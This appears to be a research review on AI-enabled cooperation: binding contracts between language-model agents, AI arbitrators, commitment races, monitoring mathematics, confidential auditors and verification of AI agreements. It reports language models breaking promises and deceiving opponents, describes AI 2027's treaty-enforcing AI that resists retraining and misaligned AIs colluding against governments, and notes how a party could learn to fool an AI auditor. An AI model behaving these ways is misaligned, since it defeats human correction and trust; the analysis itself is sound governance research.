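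DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals a country's secrets only if the other country has submitted a program that will make the agreed offer and leave the weak point alone. A country that submits a different program learns nothing and faces punishment. They proved that such programs can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would expect under punishment.

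This avoids the losses in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because players can withhold the facts but cannot falsify them. The patent buyer and seller who failed to trade would reveal their values of $600,000 and $400,000 and settle on a price in between. However, this works only for facts others can check, such as how many tanks a country has, and not for a homeowner's true minimum price. It might be easier to check an AI system's goals, if researchers learn to read them from its internal workings. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems cannot do what their solution requires, and they present the solution as an upper limit on how well advanced agents could cooperate.

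### How language models use binding contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested how today's AI agents behave when something else guarantees their promises. Two copies of the same language model each had to cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reached the goal scored 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who fell short scored nothing.

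The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Across six models, players broke an average of 32 percent of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke about 1 percent, and the small model Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract about who would supply the chips for which squares. A separate language model turned the agreement into a short piece of code, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. A player who had run out of the promised chips scored zero. With contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract.

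Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. The judge model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On the boards where the players needed each other, both players finished only 46 percent of the time. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and usually not quite enough. But the players proposed fewer than half as many additional deals, and they often rejected deals on the grounds that they already had a contract.

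On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but didn't significantly change the stronger player's, so they gave the stronger player little reason to sign. Most of the results come from one game per board with each type of contract, and the models are well behind the current frontier. More importantly, the game itself enforced the contracts. The experiment shows that AI agents can benefit from an enforcer, but not where rival companies or governments would find one.

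Researchers have also begun to test language models in Tennenholtz's setting, where no outside party enforces the terms. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs that could read each other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, and others tried to deceive their opponents.

### AI as arbitrator and enforcer

For disputes about money, a fairly crude AI enforcer could still be useful. Suppose each of the two firms deposits 1.5 with one of Forethought's AI adjudicators, which keeps the deposit of any firm it convicts. The adjudicator catches nine out of ten firms that cut corners, but also wrongly convicts one careful firm in ten. Against a careful rival, being careful is worth an average of 2.85 after penalties and cutting corners 2.65, so both firms stay careful despite the errors. This could make agreements possible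 that courts would not enforce because a lawsuit would cost more than the amount in dispute.

The calculation assumes that the errors are random. If a firm learned to word its evidence so that the adjudicator always acquitted it, the firm could cut corners freely. A large enough deposit is feasible for a delivery contract, but no government could deposit enough money to outweigh the chance of dominating its rivals. A government might also seize the deposit.

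A machine can make punishment automatic and credible without being intelligent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites nuclear control systems, presumably built by the Soviet Union, that sensor readings alone could trigger. An enemy can understand such a machine because it is simple, but a simple machine can't determine whether a new research programme violates a complicated treaty.

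The same post considers a more capable arbitrator, which rival AI systems would build together and give far more computing power than any of them has. It would examine each system and report whether that system meant to keep its promises. No system could easily bias the arbitrator, because all of them would have watched its construction. But it would be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the systems did. Even its extra intelligence might not be enough to read their intentions. The post notes that no human could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, although the human brain is vastly larger.

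An arbitrator with control over weapons or computing resources could also enforce its judgments. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives an example. American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between them, despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. In one version of the story, the American AI is aligned with its makers and the Chinese AI is not. The Chinese government would have no good reason to trust the treaty, since its negotiator has goals of its own.

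### Could AI settlements end great-power rivalry?

Some AI safety researchers think settlements of this kind could permanently end great-power rivalry. They have in mind the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. Powell's example has this structure, and a trustworthy enforcer would remove the problem by holding B to its promise of 50 a year.

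The argument begins with two possible results of very rapid AI progress. One country may outgrow all the others, which would end sustained competition because nobody could challenge it. If the outcome instead remains uncertain, every country would rather trade its military power for a guaranteed share of the future than risk losing everything. An AI could hold the weapons and uphold the bargain. Unlike an empire or a government, it would not grow old, and it would have no outside rivals, so the arrangement could last indefinitely.

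This depends on AI systems being able to construct and enforce such a deal, and on people trusting them enough to accept it. As for trust, the researchers point out that leaders will probably have handed much of their armed forces and economies to AI already, so the systems that recommend a settlement to a president may be the ones he relies on for everything else. He would only have to trust them enough to prefer the deal to a war or to falling hopelessly behind.

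One objection to the first condition is that rivals may want incompatible things. The researchers reply that two countries that both want an indivisible prize would do better to draw lots, with odds that reflect their strength, than to fight. This fails only if each country values the other's suffering for its own sake, which the researchers consider far-fetched. Another objection is that governments may forbid their AI systems to bargain. But leaders could do the bargaining themselves or use other systems, unless they had already bound themselves never to make a deal.

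The hardest objection is that countries may be unable to verify the AI that enforces their agreement. If a country uses another AI to check the enforcer, it then has to check that AI too, and this can go on forever. Reading the numbers that make up an AI model does not reveal how it will behave, and somebody might have sabotaged its training. The proposed answer is that verification doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough. Rivals could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's systems, or keep the enforcer in joint custody.

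The territory example shows what "good enough" could mean. Suppose the treaty gives A 60 a year, but the enforcer may secretly serve B, in which case A gets nothing. A still prefers the treaty to a war worth 48 if the chance of this is below 20 percent. So the endless series of checks can stop once A's expected loss from the remaining doubt is smaller than the treaty's advantage over war.

But nobody yet knows how to estimate that chance for an advanced AI. A second inspector helps much less if it has the same blind spots as the first, which may well happen if the two countries train their AI systems in similar ways. AI systems with their own goals might also cooperate against both governments, as the negotiators in *AI 2027* could. Training the enforcer jointly offers no protection if nobody can verify the systems doing the training.

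Timing matters as much as reliability. Fast AI progress could produce the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model. The prospect of falling behind gives countries a stronger reason to negotiate, as the researchers say, but it also gives them a stronger reason to attack while they can. The enforcer has to be ready, and both sides have to trust it, before the weaker side decides it can't wait any longer. The researchers admit that building this trust may be slow, and that one country could win outright in the meantime.

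They also expect that countries would begin with small agreements and extend them, instead of giving up their armies all at once. Powell's article gives this some support. In its model, countries never fight when each concession shifts power only slightly. A concession that shifts power abruptly, such as a mountain pass with great military value, can cause a war. However, a country that makes even a small concession is weaker in the next round of bargaining, and each time the stronger side demands the most its rival will accept. Gradual agreements might therefore keep the peace while one country steadily loses power.

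### Extortion and the race to commit

The two firms can illustrate Forethought's worry that binding threats would encourage extortion. Suppose Firm B can cut corners and also sabotage Firm A, which costs B 2 and A 10. Normally B would never sabotage A, because it would only lose money, and both firms would still earn 1. With programs that read each other, B can submit one that always cuts corners and also sabotages A unless A's program is always careful. A then earns 0 if it gives in and at most −9 if it refuses, so it gives in and B earns 4. This leaves A worse off than if neither firm could make binding commitments.

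This is also an equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. His theorem guarantees players only what they could secure against rivals determined to hurt them, and sabotage lowers this minimum from 1 to −9. Commitment therefore lets rivals reach worse outcomes as well as the better ones described in these proposals.

A's best defence is to commit first to never giving in. If B already knows of that commitment, B would lose 2 by sabotaging A and gain nothing. But B has the same reason to commit before A does. The firms are like drivers in a game of chicken, where one driver can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but both crash if both do it.

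The territory dispute could end this way too. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 65 a year, and B, before learning of this, binds itself to accept no less than 50. If only one of them had made its demand, the other would have done better to accept it than to fight. But the demands add up to 115 and neither country can back down, so the technology that was supposed to prevent a war has made one unavoidable.

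DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how advanced AI systems might make commitments without knowing each other's. Before bargaining, they can commit to constraints on how they will bargain, and can choose how much to learn about each other's commitments. An AI might deliberately avoid information about its rival, because the rival has little reason to make a threat that its target won't hear about. This is risky because the rival might do the same, and both would then commit without knowing what the other had done.

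An AI could make its commitment to a demand more flexible by adding a rule that both sides will renegotiate if their demands turn out to be incompatible. DiGiovanni also mentions surrogate goals, which would make an AI respond to threats against something unimportant as it would to threats against something its principal values. A threatener could then target the unimportant thing, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat. Both ideas require AI systems to show each other that their commitments are genuine, and the renegotiation rule must not reward whoever starts with the greedier demand. DiGiovanni's model does not assume that the two sides will settle on an equilibrium, so it does not guarantee that they would adopt such safeguards in time.

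### Agreements that nobody can correct

A treaty that nobody can break may also be impossible to repair. Consensus-1 is credible because it ignores later orders and resists retraining. If its designers define a forbidden weapon badly, or fail to foresee an important invention, it will keep enforcing the mistake. Wyse and colleagues similarly note that their coded contracts are precise but may work poorly where the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

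Supporters of permanent settlements can reply that permanence is what a race to the bottom lacks. If competitors no longer have to fear one another, they can keep the things that competition would otherwise make them sacrifice. A settlement also need not make everything permanent. Countries could give up military force for good but leave their culture and laws open to change. This would work only if the people who sign the settlement want that freedom. A settlement reflects who holds power when it is signed and what they want, so an early one could preserve bad aims as securely as good ones.

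The treaty could allow amendments that every country accepts. Countries could then correct mistakes that hurt all of them, but a country that benefits from a mistake could veto the correction. Majority voting would remove the veto, but each country would then have to worry that the others might vote away the protection it disarmed to get.

An expiry date has a different drawback. If the treaty protects A for thirty years while B keeps growing stronger, A will face Powell's problem again as the thirtieth year approaches and will have a reason to attack before the protection ends. A treaty could avoid this by also preventing B from gaining a military advantage during those years, but that requires knowing what B is building.

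## Checking compliance with AI monitors

Monitoring only has to catch enough violations of an agreement, soon enough, that cheating isn't worthwhile.

### How much detection an agreement needs

Suppose the two firms have agreed to be careful, and each threatens to cut corners permanently if it catches the other cheating. Their earnings vary for many reasons, so neither can tell from its own accounts whether the other has cheated, and both rely on a monitor.

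Let *T* be the cheat's monthly payoff, *R* the payoff when both comply, and *P* the payoff after the agreement collapses. In the two-firm game, *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. Each firm weights next month's earnings by *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to this month's.

A firm that cheats for one month gains *T* − *R*. If the monitor catches it, it loses *R* − *P* in every later month. The first of these losses counts for *d*(*R* − *P*), the next for *d*²(*R* − *P*), and so on, which adds up to *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*). If *q* is the chance of detection, the expected loss is *q* times this sum. Complying therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

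*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*)).

If a firm gains nothing by cheating for one month, it also gains nothing by cheating for several, because it faces the same choice each month. The table gives the lowest monthly chance of detection that is enough to deter cheating, both in the original game and in one with a larger temptation to cheat.

| Weight on next month (*d*) | Cheat earns 4 | Cheat earns 5.5 |
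|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 50% | No monitor is good enough |

If managers give the agreement's later benefits a weight of 0.9, a monitor that catches 6 percent of cheating is good enough, but at a weight of 0.5 it has to catch half. Even managers who aren't short-sighted may give those benefits a low weight if they expect the race to be won or lost within a few months. Such races therefore need much better monitoring and leave less time to build it.

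How often the monitor checks also matters. A firm that gives payoffs a month away a weight of 0.9 gives payoffs a year away a weight of only 0.28. Under perfect annual inspections, a firm could cheat for the whole year, gain about 7.2, and then lose only about 5.6. Those inspections would therefore not deter cheating, but a monthly check that catches 6 percent of it would. This is probably the best argument for using AI here, since software can check every day at little extra cost.

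### What false alarms do to an agreement

The analysis so far has assumed that the monitor never accuses an innocent firm. Suppose instead that each month brings a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and that the first alarm ends the agreement. The agreement will then last 20 months on average, with a 46 percent chance of collapsing within a year. Larger agreements are more fragile. If each of fifty firms has an independent 5 percent chance of being falsely accused each month, the chance of at least one false accusation in the first month is 92 percent.

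False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a firm has less to lose by cheating if the agreement will probably collapse anyway. With a weight of 0.9, a permanent agreement between the two firms is worth 20 more to each of them than no agreement. The 5 percent false-alarm rate reduces this gain to 13.8. Cheating now has to have a 13 percent chance of setting off an alarm, instead of 6 percent, for firms to be deterred.

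If the agreement works, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. Even if the firms know this, they have to respond to alarms, or cheating would be safe. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied the same problem in price-fixing cartels and showed that temporary price wars could hold a cartel together. If the two firms suspend their agreement for three months after an alarm instead of ending it, the agreement is worth 17.8 to each, but this milder penalty requires a 28 percent chance of detection to deter cheating.

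Another remedy is to check again before punishing anyone. If a second, independent monitor also has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that both raise a false alarm in the same month is 0.25 percent, or about once in 33 years. If each catches 60 percent of cheating, both catch it 36 percent of the time, which is still more than enough to deter patient firms. These figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent, which would not be true of two copies of the same AI model.

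### Detection and compliance at sea and in forests

Satellite data already help to police fishing and logging, and the results show why detecting violations is different from stopping them.

Many large ships broadcast their position to avoid collisions, but crews can switch the signal off and some countries don't require it for fishing boats. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Fernando Paolo and colleagues used machine learning to find vessels in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, and compared them with the public broadcasts. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. Many of these were probably fishing legally, and some may have reported their positions privately to governments. The study greatly improved the map of fishing activity, but it did not test whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

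In a 2025 study in *Science*, Raphaël Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal protected areas they examined, and about two thirds of those vessels were not publicly tracked. Another *Science* study that year, by Jennifer Raynor and colleagues, found little or no industrial fishing in most of the protected areas it covered, all of which strictly ban it. Both findings can be true because many protected areas allow industrial fishing. But governments may have put the strict bans where few crews wanted to fish, so low fishing there is weak evidence that monitoring deters anyone.

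Since 2004, Brazil's space agency has used satellite images to send frequent alerts about forest clearing in the Amazon to the environmental police, who can fine landowners and seize equipment. Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha used clouds as a natural experiment and found that where clouds hid the forest from the satellite, the police issued fewer fines and people cleared more forest the following year. The economists estimated that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half reduced clearing by about a quarter.

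The alerts did much less to limit clearing when the government acted on them less. Along with other conservation policies, they had helped cut annual clearing from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012. After President Jair Bolsonaro took office in 2019, the alerts continued but enforcement weakened, and by 2021 clearing had risen to about 13,000 square kilometres. In the two-firm formula, this is like leaving the chance of detection *q* unchanged while shrinking *R* − *P*, the loss from getting caught.

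Human analysts interpreted much of the Brazilian imagery, so this evidence supports frequent, cheap detection rather than AI specifically. AI could lower the cost of detection further, but enforcement would still need police.

### A confidential AI auditor

Satellites can detect fishing boats and cleared forests, but many agreements concern records that a party has good reason to hide. Forethought's design for a confidential auditor extends its idea of a discreet AI inspector to companies and other organizations.

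Suppose Firm A wants to prove to Firm B that it tests every version of its product before release, but the test records would also reveal A's designs. The firms jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of A's records and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both firms, along with how good its access was and whether it noticed any attempt to mislead it. A's data is then deleted from the auditor's servers.

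Access is essential because A could otherwise supply forged records. Forethought therefore proposes an early project to build a system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, and to measure how often it succeeds. Forethought considers the full design technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability. Possible early uses include checking whether documents withheld from a court are really privileged, or whether a company's products come from ethical suppliers, without revealing who those suppliers are.

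A similar arrangement could help the public check on institutions. It is a form of structured transparency, which lets outsiders learn the answers to particular questions without seeing all the underlying data. An AI system would compare an agency's internal records with its public statements and flag contradictions, and people would review the serious ones. Britain's Post Office, for example, wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using data from faulty accounting software. A system that could read the internal fault reports might have exposed the problem sooner. Oversight bodies that already have access to such records could try this with current AI, but finding contradictions would be much harder if the institution manipulated the records first.

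*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on LessWrong, describes a working prototype. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the instructions to the AI model, any other code and the outputs. They then send their encrypted data to a secure computer, which runs the plan. The model's parameters are public, so both parties can test it beforehand, but a party that wants to cheat can also practise fooling it.

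The plan can restrict the output to a single yes or no. Each run would then reveal at most one bit of information, even if the model used its answer to leak a secret. A weekly check would release at most 52 bits a year. That is far too little to copy a product's design, but a competitor could learn from it whether a certain technique was in use.

If the auditor wrongly reports a violation, the accused party can submit more evidence or propose another question that would clear it. The secure computer evaluates the appeal without showing the evidence to the other side, and a public log records every attempt, so others can see if a party keeps trying until it gets a favourable answer. According to the post, this can resolve almost any dispute because an innocent party will have evidence that clears it, but that seems too optimistic. A company accused of mislabelling a test can produce the test,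 but one accused of running a secret laboratory may have no document to show that the laboratory doesn't exist.

The prototype can verify that the records it received satisfy a rule, but not that the company has no other records. The post proposes combining it with human auditors who have broad access and return regularly to look for activity outside the monitored system. One commenter suggests connecting the secure computer directly to a company's data centre, so that the company can't choose what to submit. This would make tampering harder but would not reveal a second data centre.

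### What secure hardware adds

The prototype runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer isolated from the rest so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read what happens inside. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running. Before sending any data, the other party can use the attestation to check that the program is one that releases only a yes or no and deletes everything else.

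*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) applies this to an old problem in economics. An inventor has to describe an idea to get an investor to pay for it, but an investor who has heard the idea no longer needs to pay. The paper proposes that the two sides send AI agents to negotiate inside secure hardware. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the invention and the whole conversation.

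Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the inventor can't safely reveal it, she keeps it to herself and has $400,000. In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, the inventor's and investor's agents split the gain equally, so the investor pays $700,000 and each side ends up $300,000 better off. Occasional mistakes by the agents don't destroy this benefit if the investor caps what his agent may spend and the inventor's agent can refuse low offers.

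Cryptography can also prove selected facts about an object without revealing the object, but the person requesting the proof has to know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds, and discovers after paying that it is an elephant. Similarly, an auditor that can read all of a company's records has an advantage over one that can only check a list of claims, because it may notice a problem nobody thought to ask about.

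*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses deleting an AI agent's memory as a new kind of commitment, in which a party proves that it has forgotten something. The paper's example is an imaginary pill that erases selected memories and leaves proof that the person took it. With such a pill, two hostile countries could let each other's generals inspect their bases, negotiate using what they saw, and then forget the details. People cannot provably forget in this way, but an AI agent in secure hardware could. The result of the negotiation would still reveal something, because a government whose agent recommends large concessions learns that its rival is strong.

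The security of these checks depends on the hardware, and researchers have extracted secrets from such systems, for example by observing the timing of operations or patterns of memory use. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among several providers, so that nobody can read it unless the providers collude. Suppose three providers would have to collude, each breach has a 50 percent chance of detection, and each provider would pay a $1 million penalty if caught. The chance of escaping detection is then one in eight, and in their model the arrangement protects secrets worth up to $21 million. That may be enough for many inventions, but a military secret could be worth more than any penalty a hardware company could pay.

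AI agents must also recognize when they are in a secure environment. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. A judge model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table gives the average scores across all ten models.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
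|---|---|
| It is not secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is supposedly secure, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. A valid attestation raised average disclosure only slightly, because some models disclosed more and others less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as it did without proof, while GPT-4o disclosed about 70 percent less. The models also disclosed more in response to an unsupported claim, which a dishonest negotiator could easily make.

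The agents in this experiment were not really in secure hardware, and a cautious reply may reflect good bargaining rather than doubts about security. Still, the experiment shows that secure hardware is not enough if the agents using it can't tell what its proofs mean. In Bottazzi and Park's earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a protected setting than when they couldn't.

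### Checking agreements on AI development

Nuclear inspectors often have something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can establish that an AI model is harmless. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between rival governments.

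Most proposals for AI agreements therefore start with specialized chips, which companies need in large numbers to train the most capable models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what known chips are doing and checking that there are no large undeclared uses.

To check known chips, inspectors can ask the owner to declare each job and record a digital fingerprint of the model, data and code. The fingerprint reveals none of the contents, but it would no longer match if the owner altered them. Inspectors could later rerun a sample of the work on a secure computer and compare the results. They could also compare the declared jobs with power meter readings. If a data centre's electricity use suggests 100 units of computation and the declared jobs account for only 80, the owner has to explain the other 20.

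Two governments might not trust each other's computers to do the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. It would run tests on confidential data and release only the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related system that records traffic between chips and recomputes the work several times, so the parties don't need a chip they both trust.

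Other checks rely on signs of training that can be observed from outside. Chips that train a large model together usually have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would therefore allow inspectors to limit the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also look for signs of training in power use, heat and network traffic.

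Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement governments could verify in 2025 and which they might be able to verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
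| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One report estimates that devices attached to existing data centres could be ready within months of focused effort, while new security features inside chips would take years to spread. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer could never be sure that the manufacturer hadn't hidden something in it. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress. The two reports rest on technical analysis and expert opinion rather than trials between rival states.

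Some of the work has commercial uses, which may speed it up. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a workshop on AI verification, describes methods for proving that a particular model produced a given answer. An auditor could use them to confirm that a company is running the same model that outsiders tested. Companies also have reason to want these methods, which would reveal whether an employee or intruder had tampered with a model. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype.

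### Finding what nobody declared

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified contain only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

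Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. A million missing chips could fill a hundred 10-megawatt sites. Better methods could also let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, and so at smaller sites. If that happens, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden sites to fail before the other controls do.

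New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. This argument is only about what is technically possible, not whether the governments and companies involved would accept inspectors in their factories.

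Whistleblowers can reveal violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues regard protecting them as one of the few methods that governments could use almost immediately, although its success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person working on a secret project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any month, a project with 200 people has an 18 percent chance of exposure each month, and one with 20 people has a 2 percent chance. In the two-firm game with a weight of 0.9, the secret project would be worth the risk with 20 people but not with 200. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to report a secret project.

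Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent methods, including chip security, sensors, interviews and spying. If each had a 10 percent chance of catching a violation in a given month, together they would have a 47 percent chance, almost enough for a race in which the weight on next month is only 0.5. But using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each method had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one would be nearly 6 percent, so the parties would need a way to investigate an alarm before abandoning the agreement.

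Rules on research are harder to check than rules on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing training data, for example to enforce a limit on text written by other AI systems. Inspectors could also stop developers from using a forbidden training method on monitored chips, though they could not stop someone from inventing the method and testing it in a secret data centre. Most plausible agreements would require monitoring of the largest data centres, and keeping the method off those would still slow its use.

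Even perfect verification shows only that the parties are following the rule they wrote. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might confirm that a model used less than a set amount of computation, or scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, without anyone knowing whether staying under that limit makes the model safe.

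## Designing rules and institutions with AI

A monitor can only check compliance with a rule that already exists. Many races continue because nobody has found a rule that all the parties would accept and that would still work once they tried to get around it. For example, if a government limits the number of fishing boats, owners build bigger ones.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had solved this problem, often without much help from the state. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that local people had kept productive, some of them for centuries, with others that failed. In the successful cases, everyone knew who had a right to use the resource. The users watched one another or appointed guards who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and users had a cheap local way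 to settle disputes. Most people who had to follow the rules could help change them.

Fishermen in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best spots. Over more than a decade of trial and error, they developed a system for sharing them. They listed the spots and the people allowed to fish, and each September they drew lots for starting positions. Every day each boat moved one spot east, and from January they moved back west. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and monitoring took almost no effort because a fisherman whose turn it was would notice an intruder.

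Ostrom's principles are a useful benchmark for rules designed with AI. A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found that later evidence broadly supported them. Small penalties for first offences also suit imperfect monitors, because a false alarm then does little harm to an innocent party. But Ostrom's villagers knew one another and expected their grandchildren to use the same meadows, which is not true of companies racing to build a product. AI might shorten the decade of trial and error, and perhaps find rules for groups that lack the villagers' advantages.

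### Drafting common ground

Sometimes a group has no rule because nobody can find wording that its members would accept. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help with this. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements meant to express common ground, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and returns the leading drafts. The members choose one and privately criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

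The election counts rankings rather than strength of feeling. Suppose three of five members slightly prefer draft A to draft B, and the other two can't stand A but could live with B. A wins three votes to two. A system that added up strength of feeling might choose B, but members could then gain by exaggerating, as the owners could in Krier's bargaining clubs. Tessler, Evans and colleagues raise this problem in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) and also doubt that strength of feeling can be compared directly between people.

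*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the original experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. This comparison also left out the round of criticism.

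Using the machine brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. The procedure may explain more of this effect than the AI does, because views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won. The machine's statements also reflected minority opinions. The minority averaged 29 percent of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

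The machine's objective measured how far members would agree with a statement, not whether the statement was true or whether anyone would act on it. The machine did not check facts, and participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a fishing crew that agrees to protect the stock has to catch less.

People can also endorse a statement because it has little content. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that this could happen in large groups, although the statements in the small groups were informative. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, drafting a statement for each table, and then combining ten statements at a time until one is left. The method still needs testing, but it would let residents check the result at every stage.

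There is some evidence that agreement reached easily can have little content. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents joined groups as ordinary members rather than mediators. At some proportions of agents to people, the groups converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus.

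Other experiments with AI facilitators have had modest results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities and were about equally satisfied with and without an AI facilitator. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether facilitation helped 414 people share what they knew about job candidates. When the AI addressed the whole group, at least two of the three members learned all the best candidate's strengths in half of the groups. That share was higher than with individual help or no help, at least in this sample.

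Even a fast mediator has to wait for people to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the quality of their agreements would be limited by how well they know what those people want.

### Searching for rules by experiment

People may endorse a rule and then behave in ways that ruin it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that produce a desired result when people pursue their own interests. Some simple problems can be solved exactly, but the mathematics quickly becomes intractable, and real people don't always behave as the theory assumes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried using AI to search for rules instead.

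They used an investment game with four players. In each of ten rounds, a player could keep her coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among the players. In the most unequal version, one player received 10 coins a round and the others received 2 each. The table shows what the players would have at the end of a round under three rules, if the poor players always gave both their coins.

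| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player gives 10 coins | Rich player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Rich 6.4, poor 6.4 each | Rich 12.4, poor 2.4 each |
| By the number of coins given | Rich 16, poor 3.2 each | Rich 10, poor 3.2 each |
| By the fraction of one's own coins given | Rich 6.4, poor 6.4 each | Rich 10, poor 3.2 each |

Dividing the fund in proportion to the coins each player gives makes it worthwhile for everyone to contribute, but leaves the rich player with five times as much as the others. Under the other two rules, the poor players would do better if the rich player contributed, but she does better by keeping her coins.

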